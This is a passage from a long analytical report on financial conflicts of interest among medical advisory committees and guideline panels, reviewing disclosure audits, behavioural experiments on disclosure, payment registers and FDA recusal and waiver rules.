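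Campsall and colleagues also found organisations that disclosed ties but broke their own rules about them. Of 60 organisations that described their policies, 41 said that most members of a guideline committee must be free of conflicts. But 25 of those 41 had issued a guideline whose disclosures showed that most members had ties to drug or device companies. Some may have adopted the rule too late to apply it, because the guidelines dated from 2012 and the survey ran from December 2013 to April 2014. Still, only 15 of the 60 had a procedure for dealing with breaches. At the organisations that already had the rule, members had reported their ties and the publisher had printed them, so more disclosure would not have prevented the breach.

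### An incomplete form is not a hidden tie

*CDC’s Ethics Program for Special Government Employees on Federal Advisory Committees*, a 2009 audit by the US health department's inspector general, covered 246 outside experts who served on 17 committees at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2007. The inspector general found omissions in 97% of their disclosure forms. Most of the problems were paperwork errors, according to MPR News' *RFK says most vaccine advisers have conflicts of interest* (2025).

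The audit doesn't estimate how many ties went undisclosed. An expert may leave a box blank because they have no ties, and a fully completed form may still omit a contract. To find such omissions, the auditors would have had to compare the forms with payments, but they reviewed documents, and Open Payments didn't start reporting until 2013.

Policy & Medicine's *HHS OIG Report on CDC COI Forms* (2010) reported that the CDC had failed to identify or resolve potential conflicts more than half the time, a more serious problem than boxes left blank on the forms. This failure was the fault of the officials who were supposed to read the forms and act on them.

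At his 2025 confirmation hearing for health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the audit showed that 97% of CDC advisers had conflicts of interest, according to *HHS Secretary RFK takes aim at a CDC vaccine committee* (Huang, 2025). The audit had counted faulty forms, not advisers with conflicts. When he later dismissed the CDC's vaccine committee, he said that 97% of its members had omissions on their forms, according to Think Global Health. This was closer to what the audit found, but the audit covered all of the CDC's committees, and the forms were 18 years old.

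BioSpace's *Conflicts of Interest in Vaccine Committees Have Been Plunging for Decades* reports that the share of vaccine committee members declaring conflicts fell from 42.8% in 2000 to 5.0% in 2024. This is good evidence against the claim that nearly all members had known conflicts, but it can't rule out undisclosed ones, because the researchers counted only declared conflicts. Looking up the committee's doctors in Open Payments would be a better test.

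### Ties outside the form

An adviser can answer every question truthfully and still have a tie that matters. *Evaluation of Financial Conflicts of Interest and Quality of Evidence* examined the American Diabetes Association's 2021 guideline and found that eight of its authors (32%) had industry ties in the year before publication, and that only one author had failed to declare a tie. Over three years, more than half of the authors had ties. Whether most of them appear independent therefore depends on the length of the window.

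For *Undisclosed financial conflicts of interest in DSM-5-TR* (2024), Davis, Diianni and colleagues looked up US doctors in Open Payments for 2016 to 2019. The doctors were on the panel that revised the DSM-5-TR, the main US manual of psychiatric diagnoses. Of the 92 doctors, 55 (60%) had received payments, worth $14.2 million in total. The other 76 of the 168 contributors weren't US-based doctors, so the researchers couldn't check them.

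About 70% of the industry money that panel members received was research funding. BMJ Group's *Panel members for new psychiatric ‘bible’ received over $14m from industry* notes that the American Psychiatric Association's disclosure policy for the manual's previous edition excluded such funding. A member who followed that policy could have left out most of the money the researchers later counted.

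"Undisclosed" in the study's title means that the public couldn't see the ties, not that members hid them from the association. According to MDedge's *DSM-5-TR Panel Members Received $14M in Undisclosed Industry Funding*, the association said it required contributors to file extensive disclosure forms and limited chairs and steering committee members to $5,000 in industry income. It published the forms for the previous edition but not for this one, so outsiders can't tell which payments it knew about.

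Payments also varied widely between members, which the total doesn't show. The Transmitter's *Physicians who oversaw diagnostic manual’s revision had pharma funding* reports that the 12 people who worked on movement disorders caused by medication received $8.4 million, including $2.7 million to one of them. Two members of the overall task force had received about $196 and $793. Aaron Mitchell, a cancer doctor who studies health services and wasn't involved in the research, suspected that many of the 55 had received no more than a free meal. A list of amounts would be far more useful to readers than the 60% figure.

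### Payments after the vote

A disclosure form filled in before a meeting can't include money that arrives later. *Hidden conflicts?*, a 2018 investigation by Charles Piller in *Science*, used Open Payments records from 2013 to 2016 to follow doctors who had voted on FDA drug committees. Some later received significant payments from the makers of drugs they had reviewed or from competitors, according to Medical Xpress (2018). MDedge reports that Piller singled out 40 of the 107 doctors for the size of their payments. Axios (2018) described the payments as rewards for experts who had helped the companies.

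Payment records cannot show that the payments were "rewards". A company might pay an adviser for a favourable vote, or an adviser might vote favourably in the hope of being paid. But the company might also have wanted a leading specialist for its next trial and hired her regardless of how she voted. Serving on a committee can also raise an expert's market value. *Industry relationships among authors of U.S. Clinical Practice Guidelines in cardiology* counted payments after publication partly because writing a guideline can bring status, which can lead to speaking and consulting fees. Separating these explanations would require comparing members who voted for a drug with members who voted against it, and with similar specialists who never served.

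Late disclosure is a problem even if every payment was innocent, because the agency may have acted on the adviser's advice long before a payment appears in a register.

### Gifts to the host institution

Members of the Sackler family, who owned Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, gave money to the US National Academy of Sciences between 2000 and 2017. The gifts totaled roughly $19 million, according to the *New York Times* report quoted in KFF Health News' *Owners Of Opioid Maker Gave Millions To Body Advising Govt*. For part of that time, the National Academies, which include the Academy of Sciences, were advising the government on opioids. Public Citizen, a campaign group, says one committee on opioid prescribing was formed around the time of a $10 million Sackler gift. Four people left that committee before its work began because of their ties to opioid manufacturers.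 The institution's checks therefore caught some members' ties but did not cover the money the institution itself had accepted.

In its *Statement on New York Times Article Regarding Sackler Family Donations to NAS* (2023), the institution said that it had frozen the money in 2019 and had never used it for an advisory study on the subjects in question. That answers the charge that the Sacklers paid for a particular report, but it leaves open whether an institution hoping for another gift might choose members or frame questions with the donor in mind. Nobody has shown that this happened. Lisa Bero, a co-author of the reviews of committee advice and passive smoking discussed earlier, told The New York Times in *Sacklers Gave Millions to Institution That Advises Opioid Policy* (2023) that taking the money while advising on pain policy would count as a conflict under almost any policy she had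 seen. Becker's Hospital Review's *Members press National Academies on Sackler donations* reported that more than 75 of the Academies' members wrote to ask how the institution vetted its committees.

Organisations that produce guidelines often take industry money, and their guidelines almost never disclose it. Campsall and colleagues found that 60 of the 95 organisations in their study (63%) took money from drug or device companies, but only 4 of the 290 guidelines disclosed such a relationship. Most of the funded organisations acknowledged the money on their websites. Organisations with more thorough conflict-of-interest policies were more likely to publish their members' ties, but none of the 158 guidelines in that comparison disclosed the organisation's own. In Canada, Shnier and colleagues found that for eight of their 28 guidelines, an affiliated organisation had financial ties to the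 maker of a drug that the guideline recommended as a first choice.

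## Does disclosure change what advisers say and how readers weigh it?

We can learn little from the records of real committees about how advisers and readers respond to disclosure. An official read out members' ties at nearly every FDA meeting in the early voting study, so there were hardly any meetings without disclosure to compare. In an experiment, researchers can make that comparison by disclosing a conflict to some readers and withholding it from others.

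### Guessing the value of a jar of coins

In the 2005 experiment that prompted much of the later research, Cain and colleagues assigned 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University to be either estimators or advisers. Estimators saw a jar of coins for ten seconds from about three feet away and had to guess its value. Advisers could examine the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. The experimenter then shuffled the advisers' reports and handed them out to the estimators. The experiment had six rounds, each with a different jar, and everyone stayed anonymous.

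Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, less for guesses further off, and nothing for a guess more than $5 off. One group of advisers earned money on the same scale. The other advisers had a conflict of interest because they earned more the further the estimator guessed above the true value, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 too high. Only some of the conflicted advisers' reports carried a note, in large bold type, explaining how the adviser earned money.

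The jars held $18.16 on average. These are the average results, as Cain gave them in his doctoral dissertation:

| | Paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
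| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers earned a small bonus if their private estimates were accurate, so those estimates show what they believed. Advisers without a conflict, who earned money for accuracy, suggested values within a dollar of their own estimates. Conflicted advisers suggested values $3.32 above their estimates when the conflict was secret and $7.10 above when it was disclosed.

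Estimators allowed for the conflict, but not enough. Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4.00 and the average guess by $1.33, so estimators removed about two-thirds of the extra inflation. The rise in the average guess could be due to chance, but the rise in the size of their errors, from $5.14 to $6.69, is hard to explain by chance.

The discounting model described earlier assumed that an adviser's bias stays fixed, but here it grew when the conflict was disclosed. An estimator who had learned from experience that conflicted advisers add $3.32 would subtract too little after disclosure, when they added more than twice that much. Learning the new average wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because the exaggeration also varied more from one adviser to the next, with its standard deviation rising from $4.10 to $6.35.

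The experiment has two weaknesses. The fall in estimators' earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052). People also underestimate the value of coins. Even advisers with no reason to exaggerate suggested values that were too low, so the conflicted advisers' inflation often pushed estimators towards the truth. With disclosure, individual guesses were less accurate, but the average guess came within two cents of the jars' average value, so someone who looked only at the averages would conclude that disclosure had worked perfectly.

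Cain and colleagues designed a second experiment to avoid these problems. In it, 261 people valued four houses in Pittsburgh that had sold for an average of about $190,000. Estimators had a photograph, a map and a full description of each house, with no time limit. Advisers also knew each house's tax valuation and the prices of similar houses nearby. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four houses, and conflicted advisers in the disclosure group had to write out the disclosure by hand.

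These advisers gave figures about $31,000 above their private estimates when the conflict was secret and about $52,000 above when they disclosed it. Estimators discounted the advice significantly more after disclosure, but their guesses still ended up about $8,400 higher than without it, a difference that could be chance. The drop in the estimators' earnings, from $1.37 to $0.87 per house, was statistically significant. In the last two rounds, the researchers told everyone the true price of the previous house, but this didn't noticeably help.

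### Why advisers exaggerate more

The researchers proposed two explanations. In *strategic exaggeration*, an adviser expects the reader to discount the advice and inflates it to compensate. In *moral licensing*, an adviser feels freer to act on self-interest after doing something creditable, such as disclosing a tie. An adviser who has warned the reader may think the reader is now responsible for the result.

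Loewenstein and colleagues concede that strategic exaggeration isn't entirely logical. An adviser who cared only about money would exaggerate as much as possible with or without disclosure. Conflicted advisers must therefore have held back when the conflict was secret, perhaps out of concern for the estimator or for their own self-respect. Both explanations assume that advisers have some scruples that disclosure can weaken.

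Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, tested the two explanations, strategic exaggeration and moral licensing, separately. Many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure exaggerated more, as strategic exaggeration predicts, but a smaller group exaggerated less because they expected readers to dismiss obviously inflated advice. The evidence for moral licensing was stronger. Participants judged it less unethical to mislead someone with biased advice if a disclosure came first. This shows that people see disclosure as a kind of permission, but not how much of the extra exaggeration in the coin experiment came from it.

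If committee members exaggerate because they expect readers to discount their views, confidential disclosure to the agency's ethics staff should cause less exaggeration than public disclosure. Moral licensing could follow either kind, because in both cases the member can feel she has done her duty by disclosing. A member can't exaggerate in a yes-or-no vote, but she can overstate her case in the discussion beforehand or in a draft report.

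### Trusting the adviser less and complying more

Part of the reader's difficulty is the anchoring described earlier, which warnings do little to reduce. In an unpublished experiment that Cain describes in his dissertation, he and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the US population, after suggesting an answer that was 50% too high or too low. They told some students that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

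Many readers also aren't worried by disclosures. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study of patients in cancer trials in which more than 90% had little or no concern about researchers' financial ties to drug companies. Some people even trust an adviser more after a disclosure, because they take it as a sign of honesty or assume that companies pay only the best experts.

Disclosure can also make people more likely to follow biased advice when they have to face the adviser. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two rolls of a die for prizes. Roll A was worth more than twice as much on average, and about 92% of people in a pilot test preferred it. Some advisers would get a prize only if the other person chose roll B. When these advisers recommended B, 52% of people followed the advice if the adviser hid this interest, and 81% did if the adviser disclosed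 it.

People who read the disclosure said they trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it. They worried that rejecting the advice would imply that the adviser was corrupt, a fear the researchers call *insinuation anxiety*, and some felt obliged to help once they knew what the adviser wanted. Compliance fell when an outside source revealed the conflict of interest without the adviser's knowledge, when people could choose in private, or when they had time to think.

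Committee members who meet with a colleague who has ties to a funder face this pressure, but an official who reads the committee's report alone is largely free of it. When someone reads the ties aloud at the start of a meeting, everyone knows about them and knows that everyone else does too. This shared knowledge created the pressure in the die experiments.

### Advisers who can refuse the money

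In all of these experiments, the advisers could not avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, tested whether that was why disclosure backfired. Their advisers saw a grid of 900 dots and knew how many were filled in. The people they advised saw only nine dots and earned $5 for a guess within 10 of the correct number. Advisers earned $5 if the guess was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 too high.

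In the first experiment, with 97 pairs, advisers again had no choice, and disclosure again backfired. The advice was on average 29 dots too high when the conflict was secret and 92 when it was disclosed. Recipients trusted the advice less after disclosure but didn't discount it at all, and their guesses were on average 100 dots too high, compared with 14 without disclosure.

In the second experiment, advisers could turn down the conflict and earn $5 for an accurate guess instead. Without disclosure, 63% accepted the conflict, compared with 33% of those who knew they would have to disclose it. The average advice was 62 dots too high without disclosure and 8 too high with it, and the average earnings of the people they advised rose from $0.71 to $1.73. Refusing the conflict cost advisers about $1.50 on average, and most of those who refused gave ethical reasons.

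The third experiment used 248 university alumni as advisers and produced the same pattern. Without disclosure, 39% of advisers accepted the conflict, compared with 16% when disclosure was mandatory and 24% when it was voluntary. When disclosure was voluntary, everyone who refused the conflict said so, and just over half of those who accepted it disclosed it.

Disclosure improved the average advice in the third experiment entirely by reducing the number of conflicted advisers. Advisers who kept the conflict overstated the number of dots by 144 without disclosure and by 146 when it was mandatory, while those who refused the conflict were on average accurate to within one dot. People who received conflicted advice also discounted it by about the same amount, 54 dots without disclosure and 53 with mandatory disclosure, although only 14 advisers kept the conflict under mandatory disclosure. People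 paired with the 20 conflicted advisers under voluntary disclosure discounted more. Their guesses averaged only 15 dots too high, but the guesses varied so much that these people earned just $0.75 of a possible $5.

So disclosure can deter conflicts even if readers don't know how to weigh it. But refusing was easy in the experiment, because advisers learned about the disclosure rule before they received the offer and gave up little by turning it down. A specialist with a consulting contract worth tens of thousands of dollars has much more to lose.

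### Reputation and plausible deniability

Real advisers usually have reputations to protect, unlike the students with the coin jars. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy added star ratings to the coin experiment. In each round, advisers estimated the value of two jars, A and B, from photographs. Investors chose an adviser by her average rating, read her estimates and picked a jar. They then learned the value of that jar and the approximate value of the other, and rated the adviser from one to five stars. An adviser earned 75 cents whenever an investor chose her, and another 50 cents if the investor picked jar A. Most jars appeared twice, once as A and once as B, so the researchers could compare estimates of the same jar with and without the bonus.

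Advisers valued a jar at about 52 cents more if it carried the bonus, but only when investors knew about the bonus. Given the same pair of estimates, investors were more likely to pick jar A when they knew that the adviser would profit from it. They also didn't give the advisers significantly lower ratings.

The results don't establish Deck and Tracy's conclusion that competition for clients may make mandatory disclosure unnecessary. The experiment had no group without ratings, so it can't show that reputation kept the advisers honest. Deck and Tracy acknowledge that the bonus was smaller than the fee for being chosen, and advisers might have ignored it anyway. The effect of disclosure was also small, at about 3% of the average jar's value. Still, it was in the same direction as in the original experiment, even though different researchers ran this one, with 72 people at a different university.

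Other studies have found that disclosure improves advice. Cain and Banker discuss three of them and give a reason to doubt that the results apply to medicine. In Koch and Schmidt's experiment, advisers built reputations over many rounds and readers received feedback. Church and Kuang let readers punish advisers for bad advice. Sah reported that disclosure reduced bias in medical settings, where professional norms put the patient first.

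Cain and Banker object that advisers in these experiments lacked *plausible deniability*, the ability to claim that they had given their honest opinion. Koch and Schmidt gave advisers a very narrow range that contained the true value, so any advice outside it was a lie, which the feedback often exposed. In Church and Kuang's experiment, the system automatically penalized a dishonest adviser if the reader chose to impose sanctions. The doctors in Sah's experiment knew that the option they were recommending was clearly worse, while the financial advisers in the comparison could plausibly defend theirs. Sah corrected this difference in later designs, but Cain and Banker say that the results still concern deliberate lying.

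A committee member almost never faces this kind of exposure. If she votes for a drug that later proves harmful, she can say, perhaps truthfully, that the evidence looked good at the time. Deck and Tracy's result fits this argument. They chose jars of coins so that advisers could always claim to be sincere, and disclosure made the advice worse even though advisers had ratings to protect. The experiments also differ in other ways, so deniability may not be the whole explanation.

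Cain and Banker's argument also weakens the case against disclosure, which rests partly on Cain's own experiments. The students who wrote down a value $7 above their private estimate knew they were exaggerating, and Sah and Loewenstein's advisers knew the exact number of dots. An expert who sincerely believes in a drug has no guilt for disclosure to relieve, so moral licensing may not affect her much. She could still argue harder if she expected her colleagues to discount her views.

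In the coin experiment, conflicted advisers' private estimates were more than a dollar higher than those of advisers who earned money for accuracy. The conflicted advisers may have partly convinced themselves, though the difference could be chance. If it is real, disclosure hardly changed it, because the private estimates were $16.79 without disclosure and $16.95 with it. Disclosure might therefore leave sincere bias largely unchanged, and readers would still have to correct for it themselves.

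### Journal reviewers and doctors

Experts who read scientific evidence for a living might be better than students at allowing for a conflict of interest. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) tested this at a medical journal, the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, in *Effect of revealing authors’ conflicts of interests in peer review*. Between 2014 and 2018, they randomly assigned 838 reviewers to see or not to see the authors' conflict-of-interest declarations. The reviewers judged 1,480 manuscripts as usual.

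The declarations made no detectable difference to reviewers' scores. The Chinese science news site 科学网 (2019) reports that reviewers who saw the declarations gave manuscripts an average of 2.74 out of 5 for overall quality, on a scale starting at 1, compared with 2.70 from those who didn't. For manuscripts whose authors had conflicts of interest, the averages were 2.96 with the declarations and 2.85 without. If reviewers had been discounting these papers, the score with the declarations should have been lower. Scores for seven other aspects of quality didn't differ significantly either.

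John and colleagues report that the reviewers regarded conflicts as important and believed they could correct for them. But when the researchers asked them to score the paper again as if they had been in the other group, their average score barely changed, from 2.69 to 2.67.

UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don't Affect Peer Review* (2019), a press release from one of the universities involved, suggests that reviewers ignored the declarations because nobody had told them how to use them. A more favourable explanation is that reviewers, who had the whole manuscript, found the papers with conflicts as sound as the others and had no reason to mark them down. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody knows what the correct scores were. It does show that giving experts a list of ties without instructions doesn't necessarily change their assessments.

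A well-known trial with doctors produced the opposite result. For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues wrote abstracts of trials of three invented drugs. They varied each trial's rigor and whether the abstract named a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) or nobody as the funder. They presented the abstracts to 503 specialists in internal medicine, of whom 269 took part.

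The doctors could tell strong trials from weak ones. But according to NEJM Clinician's summary, they also rated a trial as less rigorous, had less confidence in it and were less willing to prescribe the drug if a company had funded the trial. They had the most confidence in trials funded by the NIH. They marked down company-funded trials regardless of quality. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* (2012), this worried the researchers, who thought doctors should judge a trial mainly by its methods.

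Doctors have some reason to discount a sponsored trial's findings even when the trial looks well designed, because an abstract doesn't reveal all the choices the sponsor made. But applying the same discount regardless of quality penalizes careful sponsors as much as careless ones.

The result may also overstate how strongly doctors react to funding disclosures at work. According to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), the participants knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about how these disclosures affect doctors' judgement. People who know that researchers are studying their reaction to a funder are likely to give the funder more attention.

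Two similar trials didn't find the same effect. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* tested Dutch psychiatrists with the abstract of an invented trial of an antipsychotic drug. Disclosing company funding made no difference to how reliable or relevant they thought the results were, although they were more critical of positive results. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* tested general practitioners and found no evidence of a large impact on their confidence in the conclusions, though a smaller effect remains possible.

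In the Dutch trial, psychiatrists who received visits from drug company representatives, or who took company funding, also considered the trial they were asked to judge more credible than other psychiatrists did. These ties were not randomly assigned, so they may not be the cause. But if the same pattern holds on committees, members with company ties will be the least inclined to discount a company's evidence.

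### Public registers of payments

A register such as Open Payments is the closest real-world equivalent to Sah and Loewenstein's experiments. Doctors know in advance that a payment will become public, so they can turn it down. If disclosure deters real experts from accepting payments, registers should have reduced them.

The field studies that Deck and Tracy review in their introduction found mixed results. Guo and colleagues (2017) found that the federal law behind Open Payments had little effect on the average payment, but that companies paid more money to fewer doctors. Chen and colleagues (2019) found that in states whose laws required public posting of payments, payments fell among doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose among those who had accepted more.

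These findings fit poorly with one argument for disclosure. Sah and Loewenstein call disclosure "self-calibrating", because a more tempting payment, such as a free holiday rather than a free pen, is also more damaging to a doctor's reputation when it becomes public. If so, large payments should have fallen the most, but doctors seem to have given up the small ones instead. The fall in small payments may also reflect companies' decisions more than doctors', since having to report every small payment gives companies a reason to make fewer of them.

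Sah and Loewenstein describe a more encouraging case. After the District of Columbia required drug companies to disclose their marketing costs, their marketing spending, including gifts to doctors, trended downwards between 2007 and 2010. Sah and Loewenstein say they can't tell whether the doctors or the companies caused the decline. A trend in one place could also have had other causes, including the recession.

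The evidence on prescribing is also hard to interpret. According to Deck and Tracy's summary, Guo and Sriram (2017) found that a disclosure law in Massachusetts reduced prescriptions for both branded and generic antidepressants, antipsychotics and cholesterol-lowering statins. If the law had worked only by weakening the promotion of particular brands, generic prescriptions should have held steady or risen as doctors switched to them. The promotion may have increased prescribing of these kinds of drugs in general, or doctors may have become more cautious for another reason.

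Patients seem to do little with disclosures. Rose and colleagues (2019), also in Deck and Tracy's review, found that telling patients about their doctors' industry ties made them more aware of the ties but didn't change how much they trusted the doctors or whether they turned up for their appointments.

For committees, the concentration of payments is probably the most important of these results, because the leading specialists they look for are also the people most likely to receive large payments. A register could persuade thousands of ordinary doctors to give up free lunches without reducing the ties of likely committee candidates. The share of US vaccine advisers who declared conflicts did fall over the same years, but this isn't clear evidence that experts gave up their ties, because officials may have turned away experts who had them.

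### From pairs of strangers to committees

None of these studies tested a committee whose members deliberate and reach a conclusion together. The experiments mostly paired one adviser with one reader, and the journal reviewers and doctors made their judgements alone.

In a chapter of his dissertation on organisations, Cain drew on other research to argue that groups might make the problem worse. In bargaining games, for example, groups behave more selfishly than individuals and offer less when they divide money with another party. This evidence may be a good guide to a company's own advisory board, but it is a poorer guide to a public committee, where one or two members have ties and the other ten or so gain nothing by exaggerating.

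A mixed committee may even help readers. In the last of their 2011 experiments, Cain and colleagues gave people advice from two advisers, only one of whom had a conflict of interest. People who had taken a single piece of conflicted advice almost at face value gave it less weight when they also had the unconflicted advice. But Loewenstein and colleagues describe a detailed analysis in which this worked only under nearly perfect conditions. People had to know that one adviser was conflicted and the other was not, and receive both pieces of advice at the same time, and the conflicted advice had to be clearly biased.

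An FDA committee comes close to meeting these conditions, because anyone can compare the votes of members with and without ties at the same meeting. It usually falls short because any bias is hard to spot, since a slightly favourable opinion looks like any other. When a committee publishes only a joint report and a list of ties, readers can't make the comparison either. Publishing each member's vote or separate opinion next to her ties would make it possible again with little extra work.

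The timing of disclosure matters at least as much as its wording. Experts can refuse a contract if they know beforehand that it will become public, and this was the one situation in which disclosure clearly improved advice that nobody could check. Officials who learn of a tie before they appoint a committee can choose someone else. If the tie is disclosed only after a member has joined, she can no longer avoid it. In the experiments, disclosure in that situation made advisers exaggerate more and left readers worse off. A list of ties at the back of a finished report comes later still, and the trial with journal reviewers suggests that many expert readers won't change their judgement because of it.

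## Does excluding experts with ties give better advice?

Officials who learn of a tie before a committee meets can exclude the expert, so readers don't have to allow for that tie when they judge the advice. But the committee also loses her knowledge, and her replacement may know less. Exclusion improves the advice only if the tie would have harmed it more than losing her knowledge does.

### How the FDA decides who sits out

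A federal criminal law generally bars government employees from meetings that could affect their own finances or those of a spouse or child. It applies to most members of FDA committees, who count as temporary government employees. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), an audit by Congress's investigative agency, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the FDA applies the law. Before a meeting, each member reports on a confidential form any investments linked to the topic; any jobs, consulting or grants that are current or under negotiation; and any speaking, writing or expert-witness work in the past 12 months.

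FDA staff check the form for financial conflicts in the legal sense. They also look for "appearance issues" that might make a reasonable person doubt the member's impartiality, such as a close relationship with someone who stands to gain. A member with either problem may withdraw, or the agency may recuse her. If the FDA wants her expertise anyway, it can grant a waiver for a financial conflict or an authorisation for an appearance issue. To grant a waiver, it must find that the need for her services outweighs the potential conflict, or that her interest is too small to be likely to affect her work. Ethics staff choose among these options with the part of the agency that called the meeting, and a waiver or authorisation needs further approval.

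When the FDA waives a member's conflict of interest, it must publish the size and nature of the interest and its reasons for the waiver at least 15 days before the meeting. It doesn't publish authorisations for members with appearance issues, because officials say that federal ethics rules generally forbid it. *FDA and the Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a policy brief from the US philanthropy Arnold Ventures, cites a review of 385 meetings in which 27% had at least one voting member with such an issue. The FDA also withdrew its ten-step guidance on financial conflicts in 2019 and hadn't replaced it by March 2026, so outsiders can't check whether the agency treats similar members alike.

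Exclusion, like disclosure, depends on members reporting their ties honestly. FDA officials told GAO that they rely on what members report and don't consult other sources, which they consider unreliable or not directly relevant. A member who leaves out a consulting contract can therefore stay on the committee without having their advice discounted.

Between June 2018 and May 2025, the two FDA committees that discuss opioids met 17 times, and the agency sent members 496 invitations. Conflicts led to 15 recusals. The FDA granted seven authorisations and one financial waiver. The waiver went to a member who owned stock worth between $25,000 and $50,000 in two competing companies. The FDA noted that the stock made up less than 5% of the member's investments outside real estate.

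Recusals and waivers were more common on the FDA's cancer committee. From June 2018 to the end of the 2024 fiscal year, it had 57 recusals and 24 waivers among 673 invitations, or about one invitation in eight, compared with one in 31 for the opioid committees. These figures may understate how many experts the rules keep out, since officials have little reason to invite someone they know they would have to recuse.

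### The cap on waivers

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 tightened the system by limiting how many members could attend on waivers. The limit fell by five percentage points a year, from 95% in fiscal year 2008 to 75% in 2012. These are presumably percentages of the earlier waiver rate, because a cap of 95% of members would restrict almost nobody. Searle Civil Justice Institute's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2013) adds that the law also reduced the largest conflict the FDA could waive, and that the Obama administration further restricted members with conflicts from 2009.

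The head of the FDA's drug centre said the restrictions made it hard to fill vacancies with people who knew a highly technical field. A coalition of 80 patient groups told Congress that a near-complete ban slowed reviews and kept out top experts. In 2012 Congress removed the cap. A paper in *Science*, discussed in Zuckerman's *FDA Panels*, argued that this loosening was unnecessary.

Waivers stayed rare without the cap, never covering more than about 4% of participants in any year from 2015 to 2024. But the law did not address other routes of influence. Gentilini and colleagues found that several studies reported fewer conflicts among committee members after 2007, with no similar trend among members of the public who speak at meetings.

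### What happened to the votes

Like the earlier voting studies, the Searle institute recounted committee votes without those of members with ties, in its case for 416 drugs that FDA committees considered between 1997 and 2012. Five recommendations changed, two turning against the drug and three turning in its favour. This is little benefit for a strict rule excluding such members, but the recount leaves their seats empty. In practice officials fill those seats, and the advice then depends on whom they choose.

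James Cooper and Joseph Golec, who worked on that report, later examined what happened when the FDA did replace people. In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019), they first compared the votes of members with and without conflicts, using two definitions of a conflict. Under the FDA's own narrow definition, members with conflicts were slightly but consistently more likely to vote for approval. Under a broader definition, they were significantly less likely to do so. Cooper and Golec found that members' characteristics, such as their level of expertise, predicted votes better than conflicts did.

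An exclusion rule based on the narrow definition would remove people who lean slightly towards approval, while one based on the broad definition would remove people who lean against it and could make the committee friendlier to drug companies. One possible reason the second group leans against approval is that the broad definition covers many of a field's leading specialists, who may be harder to impress.

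Self-interest could also produce the negative result, though this explanation fits poorly with other voting data. In the 2013 report, 89% of conflicts from 2002 onwards involved a competitor of the company under review, and about 25% involved the company itself. If the broader measure has a similar mix, some members may have been voting against a rival's product. But in the earlier studies, members with ties to competitors tended to vote yes, and in the 2013 report, members with ties to either side voted yes 65% of the time.

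Cooper and Golec also compared committees before and after the 2007 law. They found that members' average expertise dropped sharply and votes for approval rose. Congress had passed the law out of concern that committees were too favourable to drug companies, so on this evidence it backfired.

The drop in expertise is easier to attribute to the law than the rise in votes for approval is. If companies hire leading specialists, a rule against company ties will almost automatically remove some of them. Independent evidence supports this. Kyle and Camara found in *Experts and Financial Ties* that FDA advisers with industry ties published more and won more National Institutes of Health research grants than advisers without ties.

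It is harder to tell whether the law affected the votes, because it applied to every FDA drug committee at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. The FDA also chooses which products to send to its committees. If it sent stronger applications after 2007, yes votes would have risen even with the same members. A change in the kinds of drugs that companies were developing could have had the same effect.

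The number of people affected also limits how much the law could have done. Suppose 13% of members had ties and the law replaced all of them. To raise the overall share of yes votes by one percentage point, the replacements would have to vote yes nearly 8 points more often than the people they replaced. A rise of five points would need a gap of about 38 points, far larger than any difference Cooper and Golec found in their earlier report, where experts with ties voted yes 64.2% of the time and those without ties 62.6%.

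In the example from the simple voting model used to compare bias and expertise, 80% of drugs were good and the more accurate members voted yes more often. Replacing them with less accurate members should therefore reduce the number of yes votes. A loss of expertise can raise that number only if the newcomers' mistakes lean towards approval.

That could well happen, because a member who doesn't know a field may find it hard to spot the weakness in a company's trial. If the newcomers still back 82% of the good drugs but accept 48% of the bad ones instead of 18%, yes votes rise from 69% to 75%, and every extra yes is a mistake. But yes votes would also rise if the drugs were better, and then the extra votes would be correct, so nobody can tell the two cases apart by counting yes votes.

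A more convincing test would compare committees that relied heavily on waivers before 2007 with committees that hardly used them. If the law caused the change, votes for approval should have risen mainly in the first group. A similar rise in both groups would suggest that the cause was the drugs or something else that affected the whole agency.

### Looking for the right answer

In *FDA Advisory Committees*, a follow-up to the 2013 report of the same title, Golec and Cooper (2015) tried two measures of whether a vote was correct. The first was whether it matched the FDA's final decision. Members with conflicts were about 40% less likely than other members to disagree with a decision to approve a drug. Golec and Cooper took this to suggest that excluding such members might lower the quality of advice.

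The result is weaker than it seems because a bias towards approval could produce the same figure. A member who voted yes to everything would never disagree with an approval. The FDA also sees the committee's vote before it decides, so its decision is a poor independent check on that vote.

The researchers also treated a recommendation as a possible error if the company's share price moved sharply afterward, because informed investors had expected something else. Committees with conflicted members made 55% of the recommendations in the sample but only 42% of the approval recommendations that surprised investors. However, investors try to predict what a committee will recommend, which may not be what it should recommend. If they expected a friendly committee to back a weak drug, its vote wouldn't surprise them, and this measure would miss the error.

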